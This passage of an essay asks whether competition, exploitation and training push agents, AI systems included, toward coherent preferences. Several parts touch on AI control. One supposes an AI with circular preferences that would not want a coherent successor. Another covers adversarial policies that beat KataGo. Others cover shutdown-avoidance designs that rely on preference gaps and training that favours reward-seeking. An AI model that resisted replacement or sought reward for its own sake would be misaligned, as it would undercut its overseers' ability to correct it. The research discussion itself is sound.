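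Redescription is convincing here because the bird is choosing between the plans "shrimp, then worm" and "worm alone", not between a shrimp and a worm, and it ranks all such plans consistently by total energy. Biologists make a similar point about hunger. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* starts from the idea that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option itself. An animal that is hungrier in one test than in another may rank the same foods differently without being inconsistent.

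We can also test this redescription by keeping the crab in place for five minutes instead of three. If the bird ranks plans by total energy, it should then choose the shrimp over the crab, because it could eat the shrimp and still catch the crab. The circle would become an ordinary ranking, with shrimp first, worm second and crab last.

### Noise inside the agent

The bird's cyclic preferences helped only in a changing environment, but such preferences can also help an agent whose own thinking is unreliable. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues studied people who saw a stream of information about several alternatives and had to judge which was best overall. In three experiments, people partly ignored whichever alternative looked worse at a given moment, which the researchers call selective integration.

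The tutor's three timetables from the opening section show how this leads to circular preferences. Their numbers can be read as three glimpses of each option's value: 3, 2, 1 for X; 1, 3, 2 for Y; and 2, 1, 3 for Z. Each option totals 6. A person who compares X with Y one glimpse at a time, and gives the lower number half its weight, would score X at 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 and Y at 0.5 + 3 + 2 = 5.5. Y beats X, and under the same rule Z beats Y and X beats Z by the same margin. In a fourth experiment, Tsetsos and colleagues tested people on equally valued options arranged this way and found significant violations of transitivity.

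These cycles do no harm, since the options are equally good. The benefit comes in other choices, when errors arise after the person has added up the evidence. Suppose three glimpses show 4, 4 and 1 for one option, and 2, 3 and 3 for the other. The totals are 9 and 8, so a small error can reverse their order. Halving the lower number in each glimpse changes the totals to 8.5 and 5.5. If random errors in the comparison have a standard deviation of 2, this raises the person's chance of picking the better option from 69% to 93%.

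Selective integration can also favour the worse option. An option showing 4, 2 and 2 is better than one showing 1, 3 and 3, by 8 to 7, but selective integration scores them 6 and 6.5. An agent without late errors would therefore do best to weigh all values equally. An agent with late errors can still do better with selective integration, because the option with the higher total usually also has the higher value in most of the individual glimpses.

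If selective integration is an adaptation to noise, noisier people should use it more. Tsetsos and colleagues found this pattern, and *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* found it again in more than 140 people, with a correlation of over 0.43. A correlation doesn't show that people adjust to their own noise. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* gives some reason to doubt that they do, since it attributes poor judgement in cognitive tasks to people's failure to take their own noise into account. Selection or learning might still have adjusted people's use of selective integration to their noise without their being aware of it.

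Noise also makes incoherence harder to diagnose. According to *Noise and Bias*, recent work suggests that some well-known anomalies in human choice may just be patterns in the noise. A person who has consistent values but perceives them imprecisely could then seem to have inconsistent ones.

Redescribing the choices as consistent is less convincing for selective integration than it was for the bird. Nothing about the future differs between the options, and the cycle doesn't serve any further goal the person has. We can say that the decision rule maximizes accuracy given the noise, which makes it a good rule for evolution to have produced, but the choices are still inconsistent. Someone who predicted them from the options' true values would get many of them wrong.

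Cycles are less common in real animals than you might expect from these models. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* describes worms that preferred one odour to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The researchers ruled out the explanation that different worms had different rankings. But they got a reliable cycle only after adjusting the doses to find one, and it may be a by-product of how the worms' neurons work, with no benefit to the worms.

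The same species is much more consistent when it chooses food. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* reports that the worms' choices passed a stricter test than transitivity between pairs. It also lists studies that found transitive choices in primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies and slime moulds.

Male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, and their choices formed a single ranking of all ten. Three quarters of all triples of strains would be consistent if coin tosses decided every preference, so *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* compared the flies with 100,000 randomized sets of preferences. A complete ranking is much stronger evidence than a few consistent triples. Ten strains form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion patterns of preference, and only 3.6 million of those are rankings,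 so coin tosses would produce a ranking about once in ten million tries.

### What redescription costs

We can also see from those numbers why a utility function helps us predict choices. If an animal has a fixed ranking of ten options, we can rule out all but one in ten million of its possible patterns of choice before we see it choose.

Any preferences can be made to fit a utility function if we redescribe the outcomes. The tutor prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. We could say that she never chooses "Y" but only "Y when the alternative was X", and count this as a different outcome from "Y when the alternative was Z". We can then assign numbers to these outcomes so that she always maximizes utility. The same method works for all 35 trillion preference patterns over ten options, so knowing that an agent has a utility function of this kind doesn't help us predict what it will do.

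Von Widekind's residents fall between the tutor and the bird. Suppose they can roll a die in full view of their partner and cooperate only if it lands on one of four chosen faces. If rolling the die counts as a separate action, an expected utility maximizer can be stable in this game. It defects unless its partner is certain to roll the die. If its partner is certain to roll it, the maximizer values rolling and defecting equally, and values cooperating outright less. Newcomers that roll the die earn at most 3⅔, and all other newcomers earn at most 1. The new description helps show what agents need to see, because a visible die is easier to check than a hidden probability. But cooperating two thirds of the time has the same effect on fitness however the agent randomizes, so our only evidence that the agent values the die is that it rolls it.

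A redescription explains more when we can measure what it adds without looking at the choices it is meant to explain. We can observe whether members of a lineage face the same droughts and floods, and we can time how long a crab stays. Someone who knew the three prey's energy and timing could predict from total energy that a bird facing all three would start with the worm. Giving a separate number to each choice between two prey would not allow this prediction, because a choice among three would need new numbers.

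## Does the threat of exploitation force agents to be coherent?

Inconsistent preferences can have higher fitness in some circumstances, but a well-known argument suggests that competition should usually remove them. According to this argument, an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Since capable agents don't throw away what they value, the argument goes, they will be coherent. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) traces the argument to the AI researchers Steve Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it.

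### How a money pump works

Yudkowsky's essay on the explanatory website Arbital, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, begins with someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose she has a slice of mushroom pizza and $10, and will pay a cent to swap any slice for one she prefers. A seller swaps her mushroom for pineapple, her pineapple for onion, and her onion for mushroom. She ends up with the slice she started with, but three cents poorer. After 333 rounds, she has one cent left.

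She has followed a dominated strategy, because she could have kept the slice and the money, which was better by her own preferences whatever happened.

She could escape this particular pump by thinking ahead. Suppose she knows the seller will offer each of the three swaps once and leave as soon as she refuses one. If she accepts the second swap, she will also accept the third and end up with mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she buys the pineapple slice for a cent and refuses the second swap.

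But a different scheme works on her even when she thinks ahead. Suppose she starts with onion. The seller will leave at once if she pays him a cent. Otherwise he will offer to swap her onion for pineapple for free and, if she refuses, for mushroom. She knows she would accept the mushroom if offered it, since she prefers it to onion. She would therefore take the pineapple, which she prefers to mushroom. And since she prefers onion to pineapple, she pays the cent to keep her onion. Yet she could have kept it without paying by refusing every offer.

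Circular preferences can be wasteful even if nobody tries to exploit them. In Omohundro's example, a person prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, so they spend a lot of time in taxis. Arbital describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save lives. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant but not the machine could have saved two more lives and kept $900,000 by buying the machine instead. To avoid such waste, the administrator has to act as if each life had a consistent price, at least for options small enough to fit the budget.

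Yudkowsky argues that an AI much more capable than people would make no mistakes that people could detect, so it would look coherent to us. He doesn't claim that any real agent is perfectly coherent, since working out the best choice in a complicated situation takes too much computation.

### The missing theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that this argument needs a theorem showing that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the four axioms to expected utility, but it doesn't concern trades or losses. Dutch book theorems show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but they place no limits on that person's preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest.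 It shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a "coherence theorem". Suppose an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and nobody can lead it through a series of swaps that leaves it with what it started with but less money. We can easily prove that this agent has no circular preferences, and some people would call that a coherence theorem. But an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences, so we can't use the theorem to show that agents must have them.

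Continuity lacks even an informal argument of this kind. Bales considers an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and would still pay a penny however small the risk became. This violates continuity, but the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, because each penny buys a real reduction in risk. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people might behave like this, and Bales sees no clear way for an adversary to profit from it. Someone could promise such an AI an infinite benefit for £100, but the AI would have to consider that the offer might be a lie and that the £100 might do more good elsewhere.

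### Avoiding losses with incomplete preferences

Completeness is the most disputed axiom. Suppose an agent has no preference between a violin and a boat. If it were indifferent, adding $10 to the violin would make it prefer the violin. If it still has no preference, it isn't indifferent, and its preferences have a gap that completeness rules out.

Someone could try to exploit this gap. The agent has the violin and $10, and a trader offers it the boat in exchange for both. The agent has no preference, so it might accept. The trader then offers the violin alone in exchange for the boat, and the agent might accept again, since it has no preference here either. It would then have the violin but not the $10, which is worse by its own preferences than what it started with.

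The agent can protect itself by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. When it accepts the boat, it turns down the violin with $10. The violin alone is worse, so the agent refuses the second trade and keeps the boat. The boat isn't worse than what the agent started with, so it has lost nothing by its own preferences. The rule also never made the agent act against a preference, because it had none between the boat and the violin.

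The rule would fail if every remaining option were worse than something the agent had turned down. Suppose the trader takes back the boat after the first swap and offers only a choice between the violin and nothing. An agent that foresaw this would not have made the swap, because the swap could lead only to worse outcomes. An agent that didn't foresee it loses $10 through ignorance, which can also happen to an expected utility maximizer. The rule also requires memory, so an AI system that handled each trade in a separate session, with no record of the others, could still lose the $10.

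*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves more general results for agents that compare whole plans instead of single trades. At each point, such an agent looks at the plans it finds acceptable and picks one that none of the others would have beaten earlier. It never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. This holds even if its preferences aren't transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which it strictly prefers each option to the next. The pizza eater's preferences contain such a cycle, so the result doesn't apply to her.

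### Would the agent gain by filling the gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do lead agents to follow dominated strategies. One way to make their case is to picture the agent as a committee of two members, each with a veto. The committee will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. Offer A is worth 5 to the first member and −1 to the second, and offer B is the reverse. If the committee waits to see which offer arrives, the member who would lose from it vetoes it. The table shows each member's expected value under each possible plan.

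| Plan | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept whichever comes | 2 | 2 |
| Accept only A | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only B | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Both members would gain by agreeing in advance to accept whichever offer comes. The committee would then act like an agent with one utility function, the sum of its members' valuations. So an agent with gaps in its preferences seems to have a reason to fill them.

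But an agent that compares whole plans would reject the plan of refusing both offers even if its preferences were incomplete, because accepting whichever offer comes is better for both members. It has no preference among the three remaining plans.

Once the agent has chosen a plan, it may still behave as if its preferences were complete. A utility maximizer that gave the first member's valuation more than five times as much weight as the second's would also accept only A. This matters because Thornley's proposal for building AI systems that don't resist being shut down relies on gaps in their preferences, and it might fail if those gaps closed as the agent made more choices.

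*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that choosing a plan isn't the same as coming to prefer it, since the agent could just as well have chosen another. The argument is less straightforward when an agent meets options it had never considered. For some of these cases, the paper proves that the agent's past choices can settle only a limited number of the gaps in its preferences, and that some gaps remain however many choices it faces.

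Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave. Even if a rule could protect an agent from exploitation, training wouldn't necessarily produce it. An agent that keeps losing $10 could stop either by learning the rule or by forming a preference between the violin and the boat, so the loss alone doesn't determine which it will learn.

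### Who would do the exploiting?

To exploit an agent's preferences, someone has to know about them, want to take advantage of them and control something the agent wants. Bales points out that being immune to exploitation brings no benefit if nobody is in a position to exploit the agent. Coherence also doesn't protect an agent from fraud, threats or better-informed traders, so an adversary who can't money-pump it may use another method.

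Coherence also has drawbacks. Developers who spend effort removing inconsistencies could instead teach the agent something else, such as how financial markets work. Exactly maximizing expected utility takes an impractical amount of computation if the agent draws fine distinctions between situations. And an AI with circular preferences might not want a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that consistently preferred A to C would pay to replace C with A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

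Company boards offer some evidence that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits. Many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, as the tutor's rule for choosing timetables did. Companies have kept majority voting despite strong competition. Bales concludes that either this kind of exploitability causes few problems in practice or voting has advantages that make up for it. The comparison is loose, since a board can notice a suspicious series of proposals and stop voting on them.

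### When competition protects the inconsistent

Exploiters may also compete with each other. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) gives an example of a consumer who has 3 units of food for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. On each day, she gives every later day half as much weight as the current one. On day 1, she therefore cares equally about days 2 and 3. On day 2, she will care twice as much about day 2 as about day 3, but she doesn't foresee this.

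A dealer with no competitors can take advantage of her. Today he offers to even out her food for days 2 and 3, and tomorrow he offers to make it uneven again. Each time, he keeps a little food and leaves her with a bundle she considers just as good as the one she gives up. The table shows her food for days 1, 2 and 3.

| | One dealer | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
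| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single dealer leaves her with less food on every day. If dealers compete, they offer better terms until none of them makes a profit. Her trades then bring her back to what she started with.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that this protection is general. In a competitive market, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. The theorem covers preferences that treat each period separately, not every violation of the axioms. It also assumes that trading costs nothing. According to an earlier version (Yariv and Laibson 2004), sure losses can occur when trading has a cost, but only if people wrongly predict what they will do later.

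A consumer can avoid such losses and still do badly. Suppose she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for days 1, 2 and 3. Laibson shows that trade in a competitive market again leaves her with 3, 2 and 1. This isn't a sure loss, because she has more food on day 1 than she started with. But on each of the three days, the original bundle would have been better by the preferences she has that day.

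Competition also doesn't protect people from prices they fail to notice. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2005) explains why rival firms may not expose hidden charges. Suppose a bank account costs $100 to provide, and half the customers unknowingly run up $80 in fees. The fees bring in an average of $40 per customer, so competition lowers the advertised price to $60. An honest bank could charge $100 with no fees and warn people about its rival's fees. But a customer who hears the warning can stay with the rival and avoid the fees. If avoiding them takes $10 worth of effort, the account costs her $70 in total, so the honest bank doesn't win her business. The customers who still pay the fees lose money because they are misinformed, and their preferences may be coherent.

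The number of potential exploiters therefore matters for AI agents too. Two agents that trade only with each other during training resemble the consumer and the single dealer more than they resemble a competitive market. An agent that can choose among many trading partners is under less pressure to remove its inconsistencies.

### Which traders do markets favour?

Inconsistent traders might gradually lose their wealth to better ones even if nobody exploits them directly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied this possibility for traders who all maximize expected utility but differ in their beliefs, patience and attitudes to risk. When markets are complete, meaning traders can insure against or bet on every event, only patience and beliefs determine who survives in the long run.

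Suppose it rains in 60% of periods. One trader knows this, and another thinks the chance is 50%. They are equally patient, and each divides her investments between bets on rain and bets on dry weather in proportion to the probabilities she believes in. When it rains, the first trader's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it stays dry, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ten periods with six rainy ones multiply it by

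1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22.

In the long run, the accurate trader ends up with almost all the wealth.

A more patient trader saves more, which can make up for worse beliefs. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two in a survival index. If p is the true probability of rain, q is the probability the trader believes in, and β is the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one, the index is

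ln β − [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The bracketed term measures how far her beliefs are from the truth and is zero if they are correct. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses almost everything.

| Believed chance of rain | β | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| 50% | 0.95 | −0.071 |
| 50% | 0.98 | −0.040 |

The patient trader in the last row drives out the accurate one, despite being wrong about the weather.

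These results rely on complete markets and on limits on the economy's total resources. If traders can't bet on every event, optimists may push up the price of an asset so far that accurate traders choose to save less and may then disappear from the market.

All these traders are coherent, so the index doesn't show whether markets favour coherence. Blume and Easley describe two lines of work that allow other kinds of trader. Condie (2008) studied traders who consider several probabilities possible and judge each investment by the least favourable one, which violates expected utility theory. Such traders can survive alongside expected utility maximizers with accurate beliefs if the economy's total resources are certain. They lose their wealth if the total is uncertain and the truth lies well within the range they consider possible.

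In earlier work, Blume and Easley let traders follow any rule for saving and investing. Markets favour the rule that makes a trader's share of total wealth grow fastest on average. Some expected utility maximizers want something other than fast growth, so they don't follow such a rule. Traders whose rules fit no consistent preferences can drive them out. So in these markets, coherence is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a trader to survive.

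### Opponents punish only what they find

Training selects for fitness, whereas a money pump makes an agent worse off by its own preferences. A money pump lowers an agent's fitness only if what the agent loses counts towards its fitness. If training rewards an agent for the money it has at the end, every cent that the pizza seller takes lowers its reward. If training rewards only the number of slices it has, the seller can take all its money without affecting its reward, so training puts no pressure on it to change.

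An opponent must also discover the weakness, and self-play may not expose every weakness even though the opponents are evenly matched. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo had learned through self-play and was far better than any human player.

The researchers trained a program, which they called an adversary, for the sole purpose of beating a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves but had no access to the network's parameters. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing when KataGo would lose if the game ended.

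Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and repeated the attack. The next adversary exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into losing a large group of stones arranged in a ring. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version when KataGo played without search. Searching ahead helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of games against the original version when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players.

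Even amateurs can beat the adversaries at Go, but human experts have learned the ring strategy and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues also examined versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, and these still had the underlying weakness when the paper appeared at a conference in 2023.

Self-play had probably removed the weaknesses that were easy to find, since a copy of KataGo that found one would have used it to win. But the copies all played in similar ways, and none had a reason to try the strange, otherwise bad moves that set up the ring. Leagues with dedicated exploiters search for such weaknesses more directly, though they too can remove only the ones they find.

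Being exploitable in a game is different from having incoherent preferences. KataGo consistently tries to win, and it loses to the adversary because it misjudges certain positions. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors may have coherent preferences and still lose every game to an opponent who chooses paper. The pizza eater could play rock-paper-scissors flawlessly while having circular preferences about pizza. The Go result is evidence about how thoroughly competition exposes weaknesses. If millions of games against copies of itself didn't remove a flaw that loses KataGo games, we shouldn't expect self-play to remove an inconsistency that opponents seldom exploit.

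### How strong is the pressure?

The pressure towards coherence depends on how often an inconsistency causes losses and how training measures them. Suppose an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and in one game in a thousand an opponent leads it through a circle of trades that loses it 5 points. This lowers its average score by only 0.005 points, and a developer who compares agents by their average scores would need about 16 million games to reduce the random error in an average to that size. Gradient training can respond faster because it links rewards to particular actions. Among only the games where the circle comes up, the error would shrink to the size of the 5-point loss after about 16 games, or 16,000 games in all. The agent also has to refuse the trades occasionally, or it can't learn that refusing is better.

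AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that agents with preferences face some pressure to become more coherent, but that this pressure may be too weak to matter in many cases. This is a weaker claim than Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's. An agent will make itself more coherent only if it notices the inconsistency, faces a large enough risk of loss to make fixing it a priority, wants to avoid the loss and can change its own preferences. Training can make some of these conditions unnecessary, because reward can change an agent that hasn't noticed its inconsistency. But this requires the loss to occur during training and lower the agent's reward.

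The threat of exploitation should push agents toward coherence most strongly in choices they face often, where mistakes reduce their reward and an opponent can profit. An agent trained to trade would probably learn not to buy and resell the same goods at a loss. The argument gives much less reason to expect consistency in rare choices, or between choices that never occur together. Bales similarly expects AI systems to come closest to coherence in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

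Even where the threat of exploitation does put pressure on an agent, it may not make the agent's preferences complete. Suppose an agent has no settled exchange rate between red and blue balls, and will sometimes give 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes trade a red one for 10 blue. Each time it does both, it loses 5 blue balls. AI Impacts expects such an agent to settle on a single rate, such as 12, because this is a small change from how it already behaves. But the agent could also stop the losses by refusing to give more than 10 blue balls for a red one or to accept fewer than 15 for one. Its preferences would then still have a gap between 10 and 15.

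## When does training produce one utility function rather than many habits?

An agent could become coherent even if no other agent exploits its inconsistencies, because one goal may take less learning than a separate response to every situation. An agent that plays a hundred different games could memorise a good move for each, or it could learn one goal and work out a move each time. If it learned the goal, it would have a utility function, and we could use its choices in some games to predict its choices in the others.

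DiGiovanni and colleagues added this idea to Bester and Güth's game, in which a constant k sets how much each agent's action helps or harms the other. They asked when agents that maximize a utility function outcompete agents with fixed habits, and which utility functions selection then favours.

### A single game favours habits

Some agents in the model give a fixed weight to their partner's payoff and choose a best response to each partner they face. The others always take the same action. Every agent knows its partner's weight or fixed action in advance.

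If reasoning carries no penalty, habits do as well as preferences. In the example of the two colleagues, where k is 0.5, altruists with the stable weight of 1/3 each choose an effort of 0.75 and earn 0.469. A newcomer that cares about nobody and always chooses 0.75 gets the same response from the altruists and also earns 0.469. Nothing drives this newcomer out, so altruism is no longer evolutionarily stable. It is stable only in the weaker sense that no newcomer does better than the altruists. A population that always chooses 0.667, the effort of two egoists in equilibrium, is also stable in this weaker sense. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that no strategy is evolutionarily stable when the set of possible strategies includes both habits and preferences.

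Now suppose reasoning lowers an agent's fitness, even slightly. The newcomer that always chooses 0.75 then earns slightly more than the altruists and can replace them. But it doesn't respond to its partners, so working harder no longer leads a partner to work harder too. The best reply to it is an effort of 0.688, which earns 0.473. Effort can keep falling until everyone always chooses 0.667 and earns 0.444. An agent that reasons can't earn more than that against this population, and it loses fitness by reasoning. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that always choosing the equilibrium action is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy, in this game and a large class of others.

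The colleagues lose by this change, but the two firms gain, because they no longer overproduce out of spite.

### Several games favour a single goal

The result changes when agents play more than one game. In that setting, DiGiovanni and colleagues penalize agents by c for each number they have to learn and by e for reasoning. An agent with K different fixed actions has a penalty of K × c. A utility maximizer has a penalty of c + e, because it uses the same weight in every game. If c is 0.0015 and e is 0.00001, the penalty is 0.003 for two fixed actions and 0.03 for twenty, while a utility maximizer's penalty is 0.00151 in either case.

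However, agents that use one weight everywhere can earn less than agents with a separate habit for each game. Suppose agents spend half their time in the colleagues' game and half in a milder version of the firms' market, where k is −0.5. The stable weight would be 1/3 in the first game alone and −1/5 in the second alone. Agents that must use one weight for both settle on a compromise of about 0.15. Against them, a newcomer with a separate habit for each game earns about 0.0014 more per game, before penalties. The utility maximizers can therefore resist such newcomers only if the penalty for a second habit is larger than that. This agrees with the simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues, in which a penalty of 0.0015, about half a percent of what the agents earn, was enough.

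Each simulation began with 10 agents using random strategies and ran for 30 rounds. In each round, every agent looked at one other agent and switched to the strategy that would earn the most against it, after penalties. Each agent also had a small, shrinking chance of switching to a random strategy instead.

In the first set of simulations, the agents spent half their time in a game with almost no interaction (k = 0.001). DiGiovanni and colleagues set c at 0.001 and varied k in the other game from −0.9 to 0.9. Altruism evolved when k was clearly positive and spite when it was clearly negative, and both were stronger the further k was from zero. When k was between −0.1 and 0.1, the surviving agents were close to self-interested. When k was −0.01, the two games were so similar that the population settled on one fixed action for both.

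They then varied how often each game came up, with c at 0.002. The table shows the stable weight for three mixtures of the colleagues' game and the milder market, calculated from the same payoffs. It leaves out the penalties.

| Share of games with k = −0.5 | Stable weight | Average fitness | Average fitness of egoists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.437 | 0.416 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.309 | 0.302 |
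| 90% | −0.13 | 0.186 | 0.188 |

An even mixture produces altruism because a little altruism gains nearly three times as much in the colleagues' game as the same amount of spite gains in the market. In the simulations, the surviving weight was very close to zero when 70% of the games had negative k.

A small minority of games can also determine the outcome. When one game had k at −0.75 and the other had k at 0.05, the agents became spiteful even if the first game was rare, and their spite hardly changed once that game made up more than about a tenth of their games. The gain from a slight weight on a partner's payoff grows roughly with the cube of k, because k affects how much the weight changes the agent's own action, how strongly the partner responds, and how much that response matters to the agent. A little spite therefore gains about 2,000 times as much per encounter in the first game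 as it loses in the second. When the strongly interactive game had positive k instead, the agents became altruistic. If this model applies to training, a few tasks in which agents affect each other strongly could shape the preferences that emerge more than all the rest, so counting cooperative and competitive tasks would be a poor guide to those preferences.

Selection for a single goal can also make everyone worse off. With a high enough penalty on habits, the simulated populations always became utility maximizers. This gave them the highest total payoff when at least 30% of the games had positive k, but nearly the lowest when 90% had negative k. The agents in that case were spiteful, as in the last row of the table, and earned less than egoists would have.

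### Costs and the secret handshake

If agents can see each other's preferences, newcomers should be able to displace such wasteful residents with the secret handshake. But the handshake requires telling partners apart and treating them differently, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that this reduces an agent's payoff more than either a fixed action or ordinary utility maximization does. The first few newcomers meet almost only residents, against whom the handshake gains nothing, so they earn less than the residents and die out.

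In the Prisoner's Dilemma, newcomers that make up a share ε of a population of defectors earn 1 + 2ε with the handshake. If the handshake carries a penalty of 0.01, they do better than the residents only when ε is above 0.5%. So a small penalty stops a lone newcomer, but not a modest group arriving together. The proof also covers only residents with a fixed action in a single game. DiGiovanni and colleagues conjecture that a large enough penalty would have a similar effect in several games.

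Language models can already tell many partners apart and adjust their behavior, because they learned to do this for other purposes. A handshake may therefore require almost nothing extra from them, in which case this argument gives little reason to think an inefficient population is protected.

### What the comparison leaves out

DiGiovanni and colleagues raised the penalty in each experiment until the population almost always ended up as utility maximizers. The simulations therefore show which preferences evolve if habits are penalized heavily enough, but not how often habits are penalized that heavily. The penalty for each number was 100 to 200 times the penalty for reasoning. They admit this ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops the ability to reason once and can use it everywhere, whereas it has to learn each habit separately and recognise when to use it.

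The model also favors the utility maximizers. They know the payoffs of every game without having to learn them, and they differ from each other in only one number. A real agent would have to learn how its actions affect itself and others in each new game, which could take as much learning as a good habit. The model also leaves out other simple goals, such as an aversion to inequality or to being exploited, which DiGiovanni and colleagues mention as possible alternatives.

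More importantly for coherence, no agent in the model has a rule that is both simple and inconsistent. The tutor who chose timetables by what most of her pupils would gain had such a rule. It can be stated in one sentence and applies to any number of timetables, yet it made her preferences circular. A penalty on complexity favours short rules, but a short rule need not satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The simulations show that one utility function can beat a list of fixed actions, but beating rules like the tutor's would be stronger evidence for coherence.

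### When the games keep changing

A list of habits has a more obvious weakness if new games keep appearing, because it contains no response to them. According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016) models how utility maximization evolves together with the ability to work out what others want. In the model, selection favoured agents that learned their opponents' preferences and responded to them over agents that didn't know what to do in a new game.

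This advantage can be large. Suppose a game has two players with two actions each, and each of the four combinations of actions leads to a different outcome from a list of ten. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 such games, so an agent with a separate habit for each game needs 5,040 habits. An agent with one utility function needs to learn only how its opponent ranks the ten outcomes, which takes at most 45 pairwise comparisons. Adding an eleventh outcome creates 2,880 new games, but the second agent needs only ten new comparisons.

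The agent with habits fails because it has no experience of most games. It would fail even if it could store any number of responses, so this argument doesn't depend on a penalty for complexity. The argument requires the opponent to have consistent preferences that the agent can learn. If those preferences change with every game, the opponent's past choices won't help the agent predict the next one.

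### What habits cost a neural network

The simulations penalise agents for having more habits, but a neural network usually has a fixed number of parameters during training and gets the same reward whether they encode one rule or a thousand. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that developers often add a penalty for complex policies, and that some researchers think networks favour simple functions even without one. They conclude that agents trained together may develop altruism or spite, to the extent that their tasks fit the model's assumptions.

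The amount of practice probably matters more. A network can practise a habit only in situations where the habit applies, but it can practise a general strategy everywhere. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model of this for reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens rewarded behaviour. On each attempt at a task, an agent either thinks about how to get reward or relies on a skill specific to the task. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and each approach improves with use. Some of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

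Suppose the specific skill improves four times as fast as the general strategy on a single task. But 10% of the improvement in the general strategy carries over to each of the other tasks, compared with 1% for the specific skill. The table shows how much each improves per task when the agent practises every task once.

| Number of tasks | General strategy | Specific skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
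| 11 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 51 | 6 | 6 |
| 101 | 11 | 8 |
| 1,001 | 101 | 44 |

With few tasks, the agent learns faster by treating each one separately, but with more than 51, the general strategy improves faster. A developer with a fixed budget could have the agent practise each task less often as the number of tasks grew, but this would slow both kinds of learning equally, so the threshold would still be 51.

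In the model, thinking about reward can win even if the agent almost never does it at first, as long as there are enough tasks. The rarer it is initially, the more tasks it takes. Simulations in which tasks differed in difficulty and similarity showed the same pattern. The simulations rest on the assumption that thinking about reward improves results on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as specific skills do.

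Readers of the essay raised two objections to these assumptions. An agent that thinks about reward still has to know how to do the task, so the extra thinking may add effort without adding reward. Skills such as arithmetic also carry over to many tasks without being goals, so varied training might produce an agent with broad abilities and no single aim.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic tested it on several language models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

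### Behaviour selects the motive only indirectly

These arguments use what AI safety researchers call the behavioral selection model. Training strengthens the patterns of thought that lead to rewarded behaviour, so a motive gets stronger if acting on it earns reward. Several motives can earn reward equally well.

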